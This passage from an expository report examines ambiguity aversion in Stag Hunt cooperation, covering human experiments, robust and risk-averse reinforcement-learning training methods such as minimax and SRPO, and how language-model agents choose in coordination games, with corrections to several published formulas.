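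Ordinary beliefs could explain both British results. If the British students thought that East Asians were more likely to play Hare and to make modest demands, they should have played Hare in one game and asked for more in the other. Peryman and Kelsey did not measure risk aversion, on the grounds that earlier research had found that beliefs mattered more. In a follow-up questionnaire, they asked the students what they had expected the other player to do, but not how sure they were.

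### What a game is worth compared with a lottery

A more direct method compares what a person would accept in place of a game with what they would accept in place of a lottery with the same payoffs and odds. *Measuring strategic-uncertainty attitudes* (Bruttel, Bulutay and colleagues, 2022) used this method with 228 people in Berlin, nearly all of them students. In its Stag Hunt, mutual Stag pays €25 each and Stag alone pays €5. Hare pays €20 if the partner also plays Hare and €15 otherwise, so it is safer than Stag, but its payoff still depends on the partner. Stag has the higher expected payoff when the probability that the partner plays Stag is above the threshold of 0.6.

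Each participant first stated the smallest guaranteed amount she would accept in place of various lotteries with known odds. She then chose an action in the game, estimated how many of ten other participants would choose Stag, and stated the smallest guaranteed amount she would accept instead of playing, both for the action she had chosen and for the one she had not. A random draw decided whether she received a guaranteed amount or played, which gave her a reason to answer truthfully.

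Suppose that a risk-neutral person plays Stag and expects 70% of the others to do the same. A lottery with a known 70% chance of €25 and otherwise €5 is worth €19 to her, but she would accept €17 in place of the game. The lottery is just as risky as the game and uses her own estimate of the others, so neither risk aversion nor that estimate can explain the difference.

The amount she would accept in place of Hare shows what kind of caution this is. At her estimate, a matching lottery for Hare is worth €16.50. If she generally dislikes depending on another person, she should accept €2 less for Hare too, or €14.50. If she instead acts as if the partner were only 60% likely to play Stag, Hare becomes more attractive, and she should ask for €17. Only the second pattern shows pessimism about the partner beyond her stated estimate, and it is the one Eichberger and Kelsey's model predicts for a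 pessimistic player.

Bruttel and colleagues excluded 102 of the 228 people from their main analysis for inconsistent answers, such as asking for less in exchange for their preferred action than for the other. Among the remaining 126, the median person had no general dislike of depending on others. In the Stag Hunt, 73 people were pessimistic in the second sense, 41 were optimistic and 11 were neither. The median shift was equivalent to lowering the probability of the better payoff by 6.5 percentage points in the main sample and 13 points in the full sample. This is a small effect, and 81 of the 126 chose Stag even though it was not risk-dominant.

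The same people also played a market-entry game, in which a player earns more by doing the opposite of what the partner does. The safer action again paid €20 or €15, and the other paid €25 or €5. The median person was optimistic, acting as if the better payoff from their chosen action were 21 percentage points more likely than they had said. Still, 101 of the 126 people chose the safer action, so being optimistic in this sense did not necessarily mean choosing the riskier one.

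Earlier experiments that Bruttel and colleagues review also produced conflicting results. In bargaining games, Greiner found that people gave up a lot to avoid depending on a partner, even when they thought the partner would probably treat them well. Ivanov found that more people liked uncertainty about others' choices (32%) than disliked it (22%).

### Ambiguity and the fear of betrayal

Bruttel and colleagues had to rely on people's stated beliefs. Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020), in *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion*, used a method that works without knowing what people believe and applied it to the trust game. In this game, one player can settle for €10 each or let a partner decide. The partner then chooses between €15 each and keeping €22 while leaving the first player €8, so the partner can gain by cheating, unlike in the Stag Hunt.

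Bohnet and Zeckhauser had earlier asked people how likely a fair outcome would have to be before they took the chance. People demanded a higher probability when a partner decided the outcome than when a lottery did, which Bohnet and Zeckhauser attributed to an aversion to betrayal. They argued that ambiguity could not affect the answers, because people were stating a cutoff, not estimating how many partners were fair. Li and colleagues reply that this argument holds only for people who maximise expected utility.

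Li and colleagues support this with a calculation for an imaginary player who does not mind betrayal. If she is neutral towards ambiguity, she demands a 25% chance of a fair outcome, whether a partner or a lottery decides it. If she is strongly averse to ambiguity, she demands 73% from a partner and 39% from a lottery. These last two figures differ because the researchers assume that she has a rough idea of how few partners are fair, but no idea of the odds in the lottery.

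Their own experiment added a third option for the partner, who could then choose A, B or C. For each option, subjects compared a bet that paid €15 if the partner chose it with a bet that paid €15 with a known probability. The matching probability is the known probability at which a subject found the two bets equally good. Risk aversion does not affect it, because both bets pay the same prize.

Subjects also stated matching probabilities for pairs such as "A or B". A person who is neutral towards ambiguity gives A and "B or C" probabilities that add up to 1, however likely she thinks A is. If the average for single events is m₁ and the average for pairs is m₂, then

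b = 1 - (m₁ + m₂)

measures ambiguity aversion without any information about beliefs. A second index,

i = 1 - 3(m₂ - m₁)

measures insensitivity, a tendency to treat likely and unlikely events as more alike than they are. Both are zero for a neutral person.

Li and colleagues divided 248 students in Rotterdam into three groups. The first group bet on the letter on a card from a deck whose mix of letters was unknown, the second on which of three snacks another student would choose, and the third on a partner's choice in the trust game. For the cards, the averages were about 0.33 and 0.60, which gives a b of 0.07.

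| Subject of the bet | Students | Mean aversion, b | Mean insensitivity, i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked card | 88 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Another student's snack | 80 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Partner in the trust game | 80 | -0.05 | 0.28 |

Only aversion to the cards differed significantly from zero. Aversion did not differ significantly between the snacks and the trust game, so Li and colleagues found no sign that people fear betrayal in particular. They suggest that people feel more competent to judge a fellow student than an unfamiliar deck. But subjects in the trust game were more insensitive than those in the other two groups.

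These results make ambiguity aversion an unlikely explanation of Bohnet and Zeckhauser's findings, though the calculation shows it could produce them. Insensitivity fits the findings better. With a commonly observed degree of insensitivity and almost no aversion, the same imaginary player demands 40% from a partner and 31% from a lottery.

Insensitivity may also explain some of the contrast between Bruttel and colleagues' two games. With i at 0.28 and b at zero, a person treats a good outcome she thinks is 70% likely as about 64% likely, and one she thinks is 30% likely as about 36% likely. A Stag player who expects most others to play Stag therefore looks pessimistic. In the entry game, someone who plays safe and expects most others to do the same looks optimistic, because her better payoff depends on her partner doing the opposite, which she thinks is unlikely. The predicted shift of about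 6 points is close to the median in the Stag Hunt but much smaller than the 21 points in the entry game.

### Doubt about a shared loss

The largest of these experiments added ambiguity about the situation itself to people's doubts about one another. Brañas-Garza and colleagues recruited a representative sample of 1,500 people in Spain and put them in groups of five. Each person had €5 in a shared safe that a thief might empty. The group could probably prevent the theft by contributing enough money to a common fund.

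In the baseline version, the group needed either €5 or €10 in total, with equal probability. If it raised enough, the chance of losing everything fell from 90% to 10%. (These odds are from the paper's design section; its introduction gives different ones.) In the other versions, people did not know how likely each amount was, or knew only that the chance of loss would be at least 80% without enough money and at most 20% with it, or faced both kinds of ambiguity.

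Maxmin predicts the highest contributions when both the amount the group needs and its chance of losing everything are ambiguous. Suppose the other four members give €2 each. In the baseline version, a risk-neutral member who also gives €2 has a 90% chance of keeping €3, worth €2.70. A member who gives nothing has a 50% chance of keeping €5, worth €2.50, so contributing is only slightly better. With both ambiguities, the worst case for someone who gives nothing is that the group needed €10 and is certain to lose everything. Giving nothing is then worth zero, while giving €2 is worth at least €2.40.

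Ambiguity made no detectable difference to how much people gave. They gave €2.75 on average in the baseline version and 2 cents more when both the cost and the chance of loss were ambiguous, with a standard error of about 10 cents. The researchers also measured each person's ambiguity aversion by comparing selling prices for bets on an urn with known contents and an urn with unknown contents. More ambiguity-averse people gave less overall, and this relationship was stronger when both quantities were ambiguous, although maxmin predicts the opposite.

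Several features of the design may have hidden an effect. Participants were never told that any probabilities were unknown, so some may not have noticed. Contributions were also high in every version, and the average implies a group total of nearly €14, well above the €10 that could be needed. Brañas-Garza and colleagues note that ambiguity should not matter if people care enough about the group to reach the €10 target anyway. Participants in every version, including the baseline, also had to guess what the others in their group would give.

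### How much caution the measurements imply

In Eichberger and Kelsey's model, mutual Stag remains an equilibrium as long as da is at most 1 - p*. If a person's matching probabilities follow that model, the insensitivity index i equals d, the amount of ambiguity she perceives, and da equals (i + b)/2. For the average person in the trust game, da is then (0.28 - 0.05)/2, or about 0.12. Mutual Stag would therefore remain an equilibrium between two such people at any threshold p* up to about 0.88. The joint production run and Skyrms's game, whose threshold is 0.75, both fall within that range.

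Some people are more cautious than this. A quarter of the subjects had an insensitivity index of at least 0.46, and a quarter had an aversion index of at least 0.06. Someone with both values would have a da of 0.26 and would refuse to play Stag in Skyrms's game even if she forecast that her partner would play it. Since one such player is enough to prevent cooperation, the average can overstate how likely a group is to cooperate.

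The human evidence therefore gives little support to the idea that people treat partners according to maxmin with a wide belief set. It better fits a milder model in which people give some extra weight to both good and bad outcomes. Such people will play Hare when the threshold is high and their confidence in the partner barely meets it. But the measurements come from students playing for small sums with fellow students, whom they may have felt able to judge. These measurements do not show how the same people would treat a partner whose goals were foreign to them.

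None of these experiments tested the change the theory describes, in which a Stag Hunt partner becomes more ambiguous but people's best estimate of how often that partner plays Stag stays the same. A version of Kelsey and le Roux's computer opponent could test this. One group would learn that the computer plays Stag 60% of the time, and another only that the figure is between 30% and 90%. If the second group still gave 60% as its best estimate but played Hare more often, neither risk aversion nor plain pessimism could explain the difference.

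## What happens when agents are trained to be robust to their partners?

A developer can train an agent to be as cautious as the developer likes, whereas people bring their own degree of caution to a game. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to pick actions, to favour actions that bring higher rewards. Ordinary training suits the agent to the partners it practises with, while robust training prepares it for worse ones, either by making it practise with unfavourable partners or by penalising variation in its rewards.

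### Training against the least favourable partner

Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of training an agent to cooperate with partners it has never met. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) treats it as a contest between the agent and an imaginary opponent, "nature", which decides how often the agent meets each partner in a training set. The agent adjusts its policy to get more reward with the current mix of partners. Nature then shifts the mix towards the partners with whom the agent gets the least reward. These two steps repeat throughout training.

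Suppose the retailer trains its agent this way with two simulated manufacturers' agents, one that cooperates 30% of the time and one that cooperates 90% of the time. At first they appear equally often, so partners cooperate 60% of the time on average. Stag then earns an average of 6, and the agent learns to play it. But Stag earns only 3 with the first partner, so nature makes that partner more frequent. Once that partner appears in more than five-sixths of the games, the average rate of cooperation is below the threshold of 0.4, and the agent starts learning to play Hare. Always playing Hare earns 4 with either partner, so nature can't lower the agent's reward any further, and training settles there.

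The result is a maxmin agent. Nobody wrote a belief set into it, but the choice of training partners had the same effect. If the retailer had left out the partner that cooperates 30% of the time, the same procedure would have produced an agent that plays Stag.

Villin and colleagues prove that this contest has a solution whenever the set of partners is finite. An agent that reaches the solution earns at least its worst-case training reward on any mix of those partners, and no other policy has a better worst case. Training on a fixed mix does not guarantee a minimum reward on other mixes in this way.

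### Penalising risky returns

A developer can also make the agent averse to variable returns without changing its partners. *The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes cooperation harder to sustain in a repeated Stag Hunt.

Ganguly and colleagues study agents that learn at the same time. Each agent has to try both actions to learn their payoffs, so even an agent that has mostly settled on Stag will sometimes play Hare. Its partner can't distinguish this exploration from a lasting change, and may respond by moving towards Hare. According to Ganguly and colleagues, a learner just above the cooperation threshold loses its margin exponentially fast and then switches permanently to Hare. Their formula shows the margin shrinking but not the switch, because the learner gets ever closer to the threshold without crossing it.

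An obvious defence against a noisy partner is to be cautious about returns. Under one cautious measure, entropic value-at-risk, an action's value is its lowest expected return over all probability distributions within a certain distance of the estimated one. Choosing the action with the highest such value is therefore maxmin over a set of beliefs around the estimate. A simple approximation is the expected return minus β times the standard deviation, where a higher β means more caution.

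If the partner plays Stag with probability q, the expected return of Stag is s + q(c - s), and its standard deviation is (c - s)√(q(1 - q)). Hare always returns h. The agent is indifferent when

s + q(c - s) - β(c - s)√(q(1 - q)) = h

Subtracting s and dividing by c - s gives

q - β√(q(1 - q)) = p*

When there is some doubt about the partner, the square root is positive, so q must exceed p* to satisfy the equation. In the joint production run, where p* is 0.4, the threshold rises to 0.64 at β = 0.5 and to 0.8 at β = 1.

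Ganguly and colleagues reach the same conclusion but publish a different formula, p* + β√(p*(1 - p*))/(c - s). The division by c - s is an error, because the expected return and the standard deviation both grow in proportion to c - s, so c - s cancels out. If the published formula were right, an agent would need more confidence in its partner when its owner counted profits in thousands of dollars instead of dollars. The error makes their result look much weaker than it is.

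| β | Threshold from the published formula | Threshold from the corrected equation | Threshold from the exact measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column uses entropic value-at-risk itself instead of the approximation, which assumes that returns follow a bell curve. Stag has only two possible returns, so the approximation fits badly. At β = 0.5, an agent that estimates a 60% chance of cooperation acts on a belief set from about 5% to 100% and plays Hare.

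An agent with this penalty would also turn down a partner that it knew cooperated 60% of the time, so its caution is aversion to risk as much as to ambiguity.

### Shrinking the updates instead

Ganguly and colleagues propose leaving the returns unchanged and making the agent learn less from playing Stag when its partner is hard to predict. Their algorithm, RATTL, keeps a running estimate, e, of how often the partner plays Stag. It uses this estimate to calculate a trust factor of 1/(1 + βe(1 - e)), which is lowest when the partner seems equally likely to play Stag or not. With β = 1 and e = 0.5, the factor is 0.8.

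After each round, a learner of this kind compares its reward with a baseline b, the average of its past rewards. It becomes more likely to repeat its last action if the reward was above the baseline, and less likely if the reward was below. RATTL multiplies the difference between reward and baseline by the trust factor when the agent has played Stag, and leaves it unchanged when the agent has played Hare. It also raises β after joint rewards fall and lowers it as they recover. The algorithm needs to observe only the partner's actions and the agent's own rewards.

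According to their theorem, this lowers the cooperation threshold by about βp*(1 - p*)/(c - s). But the size and direction of the change depend on the baseline. If Q is the expected return of Stag and t is the trust factor, the agent's average update favours Stag when

b + t(Q - b) ≥ h

Substituting the formulas for Q and t, and treating the running estimate as correct, gives the new threshold:

q = p* - βq(1 - q)(b - h)/(c - s)

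The published formula approximates this when b = h + 1. When b is below h, the threshold rises. If β is 1 in the joint production run, the threshold is about 0.28 for an agent whose past rewards average 10 and about 0.45 for one whose past rewards average 2.

This happens because the algorithm shrinks only the updates an agent makes after playing Stag. An agent used to a payoff of 10 does worse than expected both when it plays Hare and when an attempt at Stag fails, but only the Hare result counts in full. If the agent is used to 2, Hare and a successful joint Stag hunt are both better than expected, and again the Stag result counts for less.

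The change in the threshold is also temporary. Once the partner's behaviour is steady and the baseline has adjusted to it, b is above h only when Stag is already the better action, so the threshold returns to p*. RATTL's effect therefore depends on the agent's past payoffs. Suppose the retailer's agent has always played Stag with a partner that cooperates 80% of the time, so its baseline is 8. If the partner's cooperation then drops to 35%, Stag is worth only 3.5. With β = 1, the agent's updates still favour Stag until its baseline has fallen to about 6.2. This could help two agents keep cooperating through a temporary decline, but it would not help two agents that have never cooperated.

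The paper's numerical predictions contain further errors. For payoffs of 5, 2 and -5, where p* is 0.7, the theorem gives a threshold of 0.679 at β = 1, but the paper lists 0.58. For a second game, the theorem gives 0.552, but the paper lists 0.45. Only the third game's figure, 0.26, matches the theorem. With the correct threshold for the first game, the range of beliefs that favour Stag widens by 7%, from 0.300 to 0.321.

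In the main experiment, agents trained for 3,000 episodes against an opponent that chose a new random mix of Stag and Hare at every step. RATTL with β = 1 played Stag more than 92% of the time, with or without noise added to the opponent's mix. With β = -1, which makes the agent learn more from playing Stag, it played Stag about 10% of the time. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, played Stag about 63% of the time without the added noise and about 75% with it.

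These results provide little evidence about whether two learners can keep cooperating, because the opponent did not learn. A high rate of Stag also doesn't show that the agent learned well. An opponent like this plays Stag half the time on average, so Stag is the better reply only if the threshold is below one half. With the payoffs of 5, 2 and -5 that the paper uses for its predictions, Stag would earn 0 on average and Hare would earn 2.

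The paper also labels β inconsistently. In the theory, a positive β means risk aversion. The experimental section labels β = 1 "risk-seeking", while an appendix labels the same value risk-averse and reports that it lowers cooperation to about 50% when the partner is very noisy. Both results could be right if the appendix applied β to the returns and the main experiment applied it to the updates, but the paper does not distinguish between these uses. The algebra provides better support than the experiments for the claim that penalising risky returns discourages Stag.

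### Risk aversion that increases collaboration

*Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) seems to find the opposite. It reports that agents trained to be cautious about their partners collaborate better with unfamiliar ones and leave less of the work to them.

Qu and colleagues use "strategic risk aversion" to mean caution about what other players will do, as opposed to caution about the environment. They model it with multiplier preferences, taking the partner's actual policy as the best guess and writing 1/τ in place of θ, so a higher τ means more caution. They also give each agent a small bonus, with weight ε, for keeping its choices somewhat random. In a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium, no agent can raise its adjusted value by changing its policy alone. When τ and ε are close to zero, this is close to an ordinary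 equilibrium. When ε is close to zero and τ is very high, each agent picks the policy with the best worst case.

Their theorems concern games in which all players receive a shared reward, minus a penalty for their own effort. In one example, two robots push an object towards a target. Each robot loses half the square of the distance by which the object misses the target, plus half the square of its own push. If the target requires a total push of 1, two risk-neutral robots push 1/3 each and fall short. A cautious robot prepares for its partner to push less, so it pushes harder.

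At equilibrium, each robot pushes 1/(3 - τε/2). (The main text of the paper omits the division by 2, but the derivation in its appendix requires it.) When τε is 1, each pushes 0.4, which is the best amount for the pair. Excluding a part that caution does not affect, the loss per robot falls from 0.111 without caution to 0.100. As τε approaches 2, each push approaches 0.5. The robots then hit the target on average, but each loses 0.125, more than without caution, because they put in too much effort.

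A second theorem concerns free-riding, which Qu and colleagues measure as the difference in how much payoff the two players give up through effort. In any two-player game of their kind, with a finite list of actions and a symmetric shared reward, free-riding of a given size becomes impossible once τ is high enough. In their example, both players receive 1 if at least one collaborates, and a player who collaborates gives up 0.4. If we ignore the bonus for randomness, an agent with τ = 10 leaves the work to its partner only if the partner is at least 99.8% likely to do it.

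The SRPO algorithm trains agents to be robust to their partners by having each one practise with its own adversary, an extra program that takes the partner's place. The adversary tries to lower the agent's reward but is penalized for departing from the real partner's current policy. Qu and colleagues, who developed SRPO, compared it with independent PPO (IPPO), in which each agent learns alongside its real partner.

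One test used a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked on a five-by-five grid. Two agents shared 1 point for picking up an onion and 10 for putting it in a pot. Each lost 0.2 for every move and 2 for a collision. Under IPPO, one agent always learned to free-ride, avoiding movement while the other did the work. When the researchers paired agents from 30 separate training runs, the pairs often consisted of two free-riders and accomplished little. Agents trained with SRPO both contributed, earned more than the IPPO agents, and did about as well with new partners as with their training partners.

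In Tag, two agents chase a third, the runner, and share a reward for catching it. SRPO agents did slightly worse than IPPO agents in training, but kept nearly all of their performance with new partners and against a new runner. In the card game Hanabi, SRPO agents' scores also fell less than IPPO agents' scores when partners changed.

The last test paired small language models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. Each model answered alone, then read both answers and revised its own in two further rounds. A problem counted as solved only if both models ended with the right answer. In all six pairings, models trained with SRPO solved more problems than models trained with IPPO, by 1.7 to 13.7 percentage points. The largest gain was from 71.1% to 84.8%. When the partner was an untrained model from another family, the trained model's own accuracy was 1.6 to 8.4 points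 higher with SRPO than with IPPO.

In these tests, Qu and colleagues compare SRPO only with IPPO, although they also discuss methods that train an agent with a varied population of partners. They report the mathematics scores without margins of error, so the smaller gains may be due to chance.

### Why the two results differ

Both papers measure caution by how far a partner might depart from its expected behaviour, so the games more likely explain the difference. The Stag Hunt is a good test of this because it fits the framework of Qu and colleagues. Suppose the shared reward is 14 when both agents play Stag and 4 otherwise, and an agent that plays Stag loses 4. Each agent then gets 10 if both play Stag, 4 if it plays Hare and 0 if it plays Stag alone, as in the joint production run.

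The theorem on free-riding, which shows that caution equalises effort, applies to this game. As τ rises, both agents move towards the policy with the best worst case, which is to play Hare nearly all the time. Neither then free-rides, but only because both make almost no effort, so there is no joint run.

The robots' result does not carry over to the Stag Hunt. It requires a shared reward with diminishing returns, so that each contribution adds the most when the partner contributes little. In the Stag Hunt, the first agent to play Stag adds nothing to the shared reward, and the second adds 10.

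The games in both papers have a safe option whose payoff is the same whatever the partner does. In the free-riding example, that option is collaboration, which yields 0.6, while free-riding yields 1 or 0 depending on the partner. This game has the same structure as the shared warehouse, with different numbers. In the Stag Hunt, the safe option is Hare. If the payoffs of the joint run are divided by ten to put the two games on a similar scale, the agent with τ = 10 plays Stag only if its partner is at least 98% likely to do so. The same level of caution prevents free-riding in one game and cooperation in the other, as Eichberger and Kelsey's model would predict.

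Allowing partners to deviate further makes the effect larger but doesn't reverse it. With payoffs of 1, 0.4 and 0, and again ignoring the bonus for randomness, the threshold never falls below 0.4. It is 0.40 at τ = 0.01, 0.52 at τ = 1 and 0.98 at τ = 10. With a bonus weight of ε = 0.1, the game has an equilibrium where both agents play Stag about 99% of the time if τ is below about 2.8. At τ = 10 that equilibrium no longer exists, and each agent plays Stag only about 2% of the time. A developer could therefore train agents to cope with small lapses by their partners without losing mutual Stag.

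Shared rewards help protect cooperation if the agents share everything, including costs, as the retailer and the manufacturer would if they pooled their profits and divided them equally. Sharing rewards alone does not protect cooperation, since the Stag Hunt can be written as a shared reward minus a private cost.

| Own action | Partner plays Stag | Partner plays Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 10 | 2 |
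| Hare | 2 | 4 |

Pooling works because Hare no longer has a constant payoff. A company that stays out still bears half the cost of its partner's failed attempt. If the partner's chance of cooperating is between 0.3 and 0.9, the lowest expected payoff is 4.4 for Stag and 2.2 for Hare, so a maxmin agent now plays Stag. The three differences therefore depend mainly on whether there is a safe action and whether that action is the cooperative one.

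### Worst-case reward or worst-case regret

A developer can also change how the worst case is defined in training. Villin and colleagues point out that training to maximize the lowest reward can fail if the set of partners includes one with whom every policy earns the same poor result. The agent would always be trained with that partner and would learn nothing.

Training for minimax regret avoids this. Nature picks partners with whom the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable reward, and with a hopeless partner the shortfall is always zero. With the retailer's two training partners, nature settles on the reluctant one in five-sixths of the games and the willing one in the rest, so the average rate of cooperation is 0.4. Instead of always playing Hare, the agent learns to play Stag five times in six, the same mix that minimax regret gave for a range of 0.3 to 0.9.

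Calculating regret takes a lot of compute, because the developer has to find the best achievable reward with every partner, usually by training a separate agent for each. To reduce the compute needed, Villin and colleagues suggest training the agent to maximize its lowest reward across partners, but leaving out any partner with whom every policy earns the same reward.

That filter excludes hopeless partners but admits unwilling ones. A manufacturer's agent that always plays Hare would pass, since the retailer's agent earns 4 with it from Hare and 0 from Stag. One such partner in the training set would make an agent trained for the worst case always play Hare. An agent trained to minimize its maximum regret on this partner and the one that cooperates 90% of the time would still play Stag with probability 5/9. A stricter filter could admit only partners that are competent and willing enough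 to complete a joint run. Worst-case training would then lead to Stag, but the agent would have no practice with partners that let it down.

Villin and colleagues compared the two objectives in a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both players got 4 if they both cooperated and 1 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got 0. The training set contained nine simple strategies, such as always defecting, copying the partner's last move, and cooperating until the partner defects. It also included games between copies of the agent.

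| Training method | Average reward | Lowest reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest reward | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 |
| Equal mix of partners | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 |
| Copies of itself only | 7.25 | 0.47 | 10.19 |

The agent trained to maximize its lowest reward mostly defects. With a partner that always defects, it earns 1 in each round, the most any policy could earn. When two copies of this agent meet, they earn 3 each but could earn 12 each by cooperating throughout, which matches the regret of 9. Training to minimize the largest regret instead gives up 0.74 of the guaranteed reward and cuts the largest regret by more than half.

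Some of the worst-case agent's loss is avoidable. Villin and colleagues observe that it came to train almost entirely against the permanent defector, so it never learned how to respond to cooperation. An agent could defect in the first round and then adapt if its partner had cooperated, since that would rule out a permanent defector. Its lowest reward would still be 3. The problem resembles the ties in Nehama's games, where a player who considers only the worst case is indifferent between good and bad plans.

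The researchers then tested the agents with 512 new partners whose behaviour was close to that of the training partners. The worst-case agent had the highest average reward, 8.34, compared with 7.96 for the regret-trained agent and 8.07 for the one trained on an equal mix. Villin and colleagues prove that a worst-case agent's guarantee extends to partners that resemble those in the training set, but the guarantee weakens with the square of the number of rounds. For these test partners it falls by up to 11.25, which is more than the original guarantee of 3, so the theory offers no firm assurance about them.

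Training to raise the lowest reward did better in a cooking game from Melting Pot, a collection of tests for groups of agents. Two cooks each see only part of a kitchen, and both receive 20 points for every soup that either delivers. The researchers trained ten partners with different degrees of concern for others and aversion to losses, then tested the agents with ten new partners trained the same way.

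| Training method | Average reward, new partners | Lowest reward, new partners | Largest regret, new partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest reward | 195.7 | 66.0 | 266.4 |
| Regret | 172.2 | 65.1 | 248.2 |
| Equal mix of partners | 151.4 | 33.6 | 327.1 |
| Copies of itself only | 117.4 | 6.7 | 367.5 |

When both played with their training partners, the worst-case agent earned more on average than the agent trained on an equal mix (266.9 against 209.7), although training on an equal mix is meant to maximise that average. Villin and colleagues suggest that shifting the mix towards difficult partners acts as a curriculum and speeds up learning. They also suspect that their estimates of the best achievable rewards were too rough for training on regret to show its full value. The results come from three training runs per method, and the small gaps between the first two rows in lowest reward and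 largest regret are within the reported error.

The kitchen has no safe option like Hare, because a cook that withdraws earns nothing unless its partner delivers soup alone. Withdrawing is therefore the worst response to an unhelpful partner, and practice with such partners rewards the agent for doing more of the work itself. In the joint production run, the same kind of practice would reward it for staying out.

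## How do language-model agents behave when a partner may defect?

The agents in the previous section learned how cautious to be from the game's rewards. A language-model agent already has habits from its training on text and human feedback before it plays, and its developer has usually not decided how it should respond to unknown odds. Researchers therefore have to infer its attitude to ambiguity from its choices, which are easiest to interpret in bets that involve no partner.

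### Bets on unknown odds

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on a version of Ellsberg's problem. The model wrote out its reasoning, then chose between a bet with a known 50% chance of winning and a bet with unknown odds for the same prize. It strongly preferred the known odds, and Tak and colleagues describe its ambiguity aversion as near-complete. Risk aversion is unlikely to be the cause, because when the model chose between a sure amount and a gamble with known odds, it switched to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected value overtook the sure amount.

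How often a model picks the known bet does not show how strongly it dislikes the unknown one. A model that treats the unknown chance as 49% will pick the known bet every time, and so will a model that treats it as zero. In the joint production run, the first would play Stag, since 49% is above the threshold of 0.4, and the second would play Hare. Measuring the aversion would require lowering the known chance until the model switched.

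The model's preference for known odds was also easy to shift. Prompting the model to act sad slightly increased the preference, although sadness has been found to reduce ambiguity aversion in people. Adding a pattern associated with sadness directly to the model's activations reduced the preference, especially at high stakes.

It is unclear whether larger models differ, because Tak and colleagues' main analysis of preferences covers only this one small model. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, asked twelve older models questions that psychologists had used to study human preferences. Larger and newer models answered more like people. Claude 3 Opus gave human-like answers to four of six questions, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the older Claude 2 to one. Since people often prefer known odds, this trend suggests that larger models may too, but the evidence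 is indirect because the trend combines several kinds of bias. Tak and colleagues also found that models follow the axioms of expected utility more closely when they reason before answering, which could make newer models less likely to prefer known odds.

Choices between bets may also be a poor guide to behaviour in games. In Kelsey and le Roux's experiment with students, preferring bets with known odds barely correlated with choosing the safe option in a game.

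### Two versions of the Stag Hunt

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, including two versions of the Stag Hunt. In both versions, Hare has a slightly higher payoff if the partner plays Stag than if the partner plays Hare.

| Version | Both play Stag | Stag alone | Hare alone | Both play Hare | Threshold |
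|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Risky | 5 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |

In the standard version, Stag is worth 4p and Hare is worth 3p + 2(1 - p) = 2 + p, so Stag is better when p is above 2/3. In the risky version, Stag is worth 5p and Hare is worth 3 + p, so the threshold is 3/4. Hare is risk-dominant in both versions, so a model could easily choose it without any aversion to ambiguity.

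Affonso does not report how often the models played Stag. The paper's cooperation rates, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, come from ten other games, mostly Prisoner's Dilemmas and public goods games. Each model's combined coordination rate for six games, including both Stag Hunts, is between 62% and 85%. This rate counts every round in which the players' choices match, so two models that always played Hare would score 100% in the Stag Hunt.

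The cooperation rates from the other games are a poor substitute. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gains by cheating a cooperator, so a low cooperation rate may reflect greed instead of doubt about the partner. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth and last. In a Stag Hunt, defecting in the last round would lower its payoff if its partner was still cooperating. The models also faced different opponents. GPT-5 Nano played against other models as well as fixed strategies, while Claude Opus 4.6 played only against fixed strategies.

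Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 2% and 1% of the time, respectively. In these games, good evidence about a partner would have changed Claude Opus 4.6's behaviour greatly but GPT-5 Nano's very little.

### How the threshold changes with several partners

*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) reports choices in a four-player Stag Hunt. If all four cooperate by choosing Stag, each gets 10. A player that chooses Hare always gets 3, and a player that chooses Stag gets 0 if anyone else chooses Hare.

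The expected payoff from stag is 10 times the probability that all three partners play it, so that probability must be at least 0.3 for stag to be worth playing. If the partners always act alike, as copies of one model might, each needs to play stag with a probability of only 0.3. If they choose independently, each with probability q, then q³ must be at least 0.3, which requires q to be at least about 0.67.

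An agent may know how often each partner cooperates without knowing how their choices are linked. In the worst case, no two partners defect at the same time, so their chances of defecting add. With three partners who each cooperate with probability q, the chance that at least one defects is then 3(1 - q). This chance can be at most 0.7, so q must be at least 1 - 0.7/3 ≈ 0.77.

Suppose an agent knows that each of its three partners cooperates 70% of the time. If their choices are independent, all three cooperate 34% of the time, and Stag is worth 3.43. If the agent doesn't know how their choices are correlated, the probability that all three cooperate could be as low as 1 - 3 × 0.3 = 0.1, which makes Stag worth only 1. A maxmin agent therefore plays Hare, even though it knows each partner's exact probability of cooperating.

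Both requirements rise with the number of partners. The table shows how likely each partner must be to cooperate if the joint threshold stays at 0.3.

| Number of partners | Always act alike | Choose independently | Link unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.93 |

### A deceptive member

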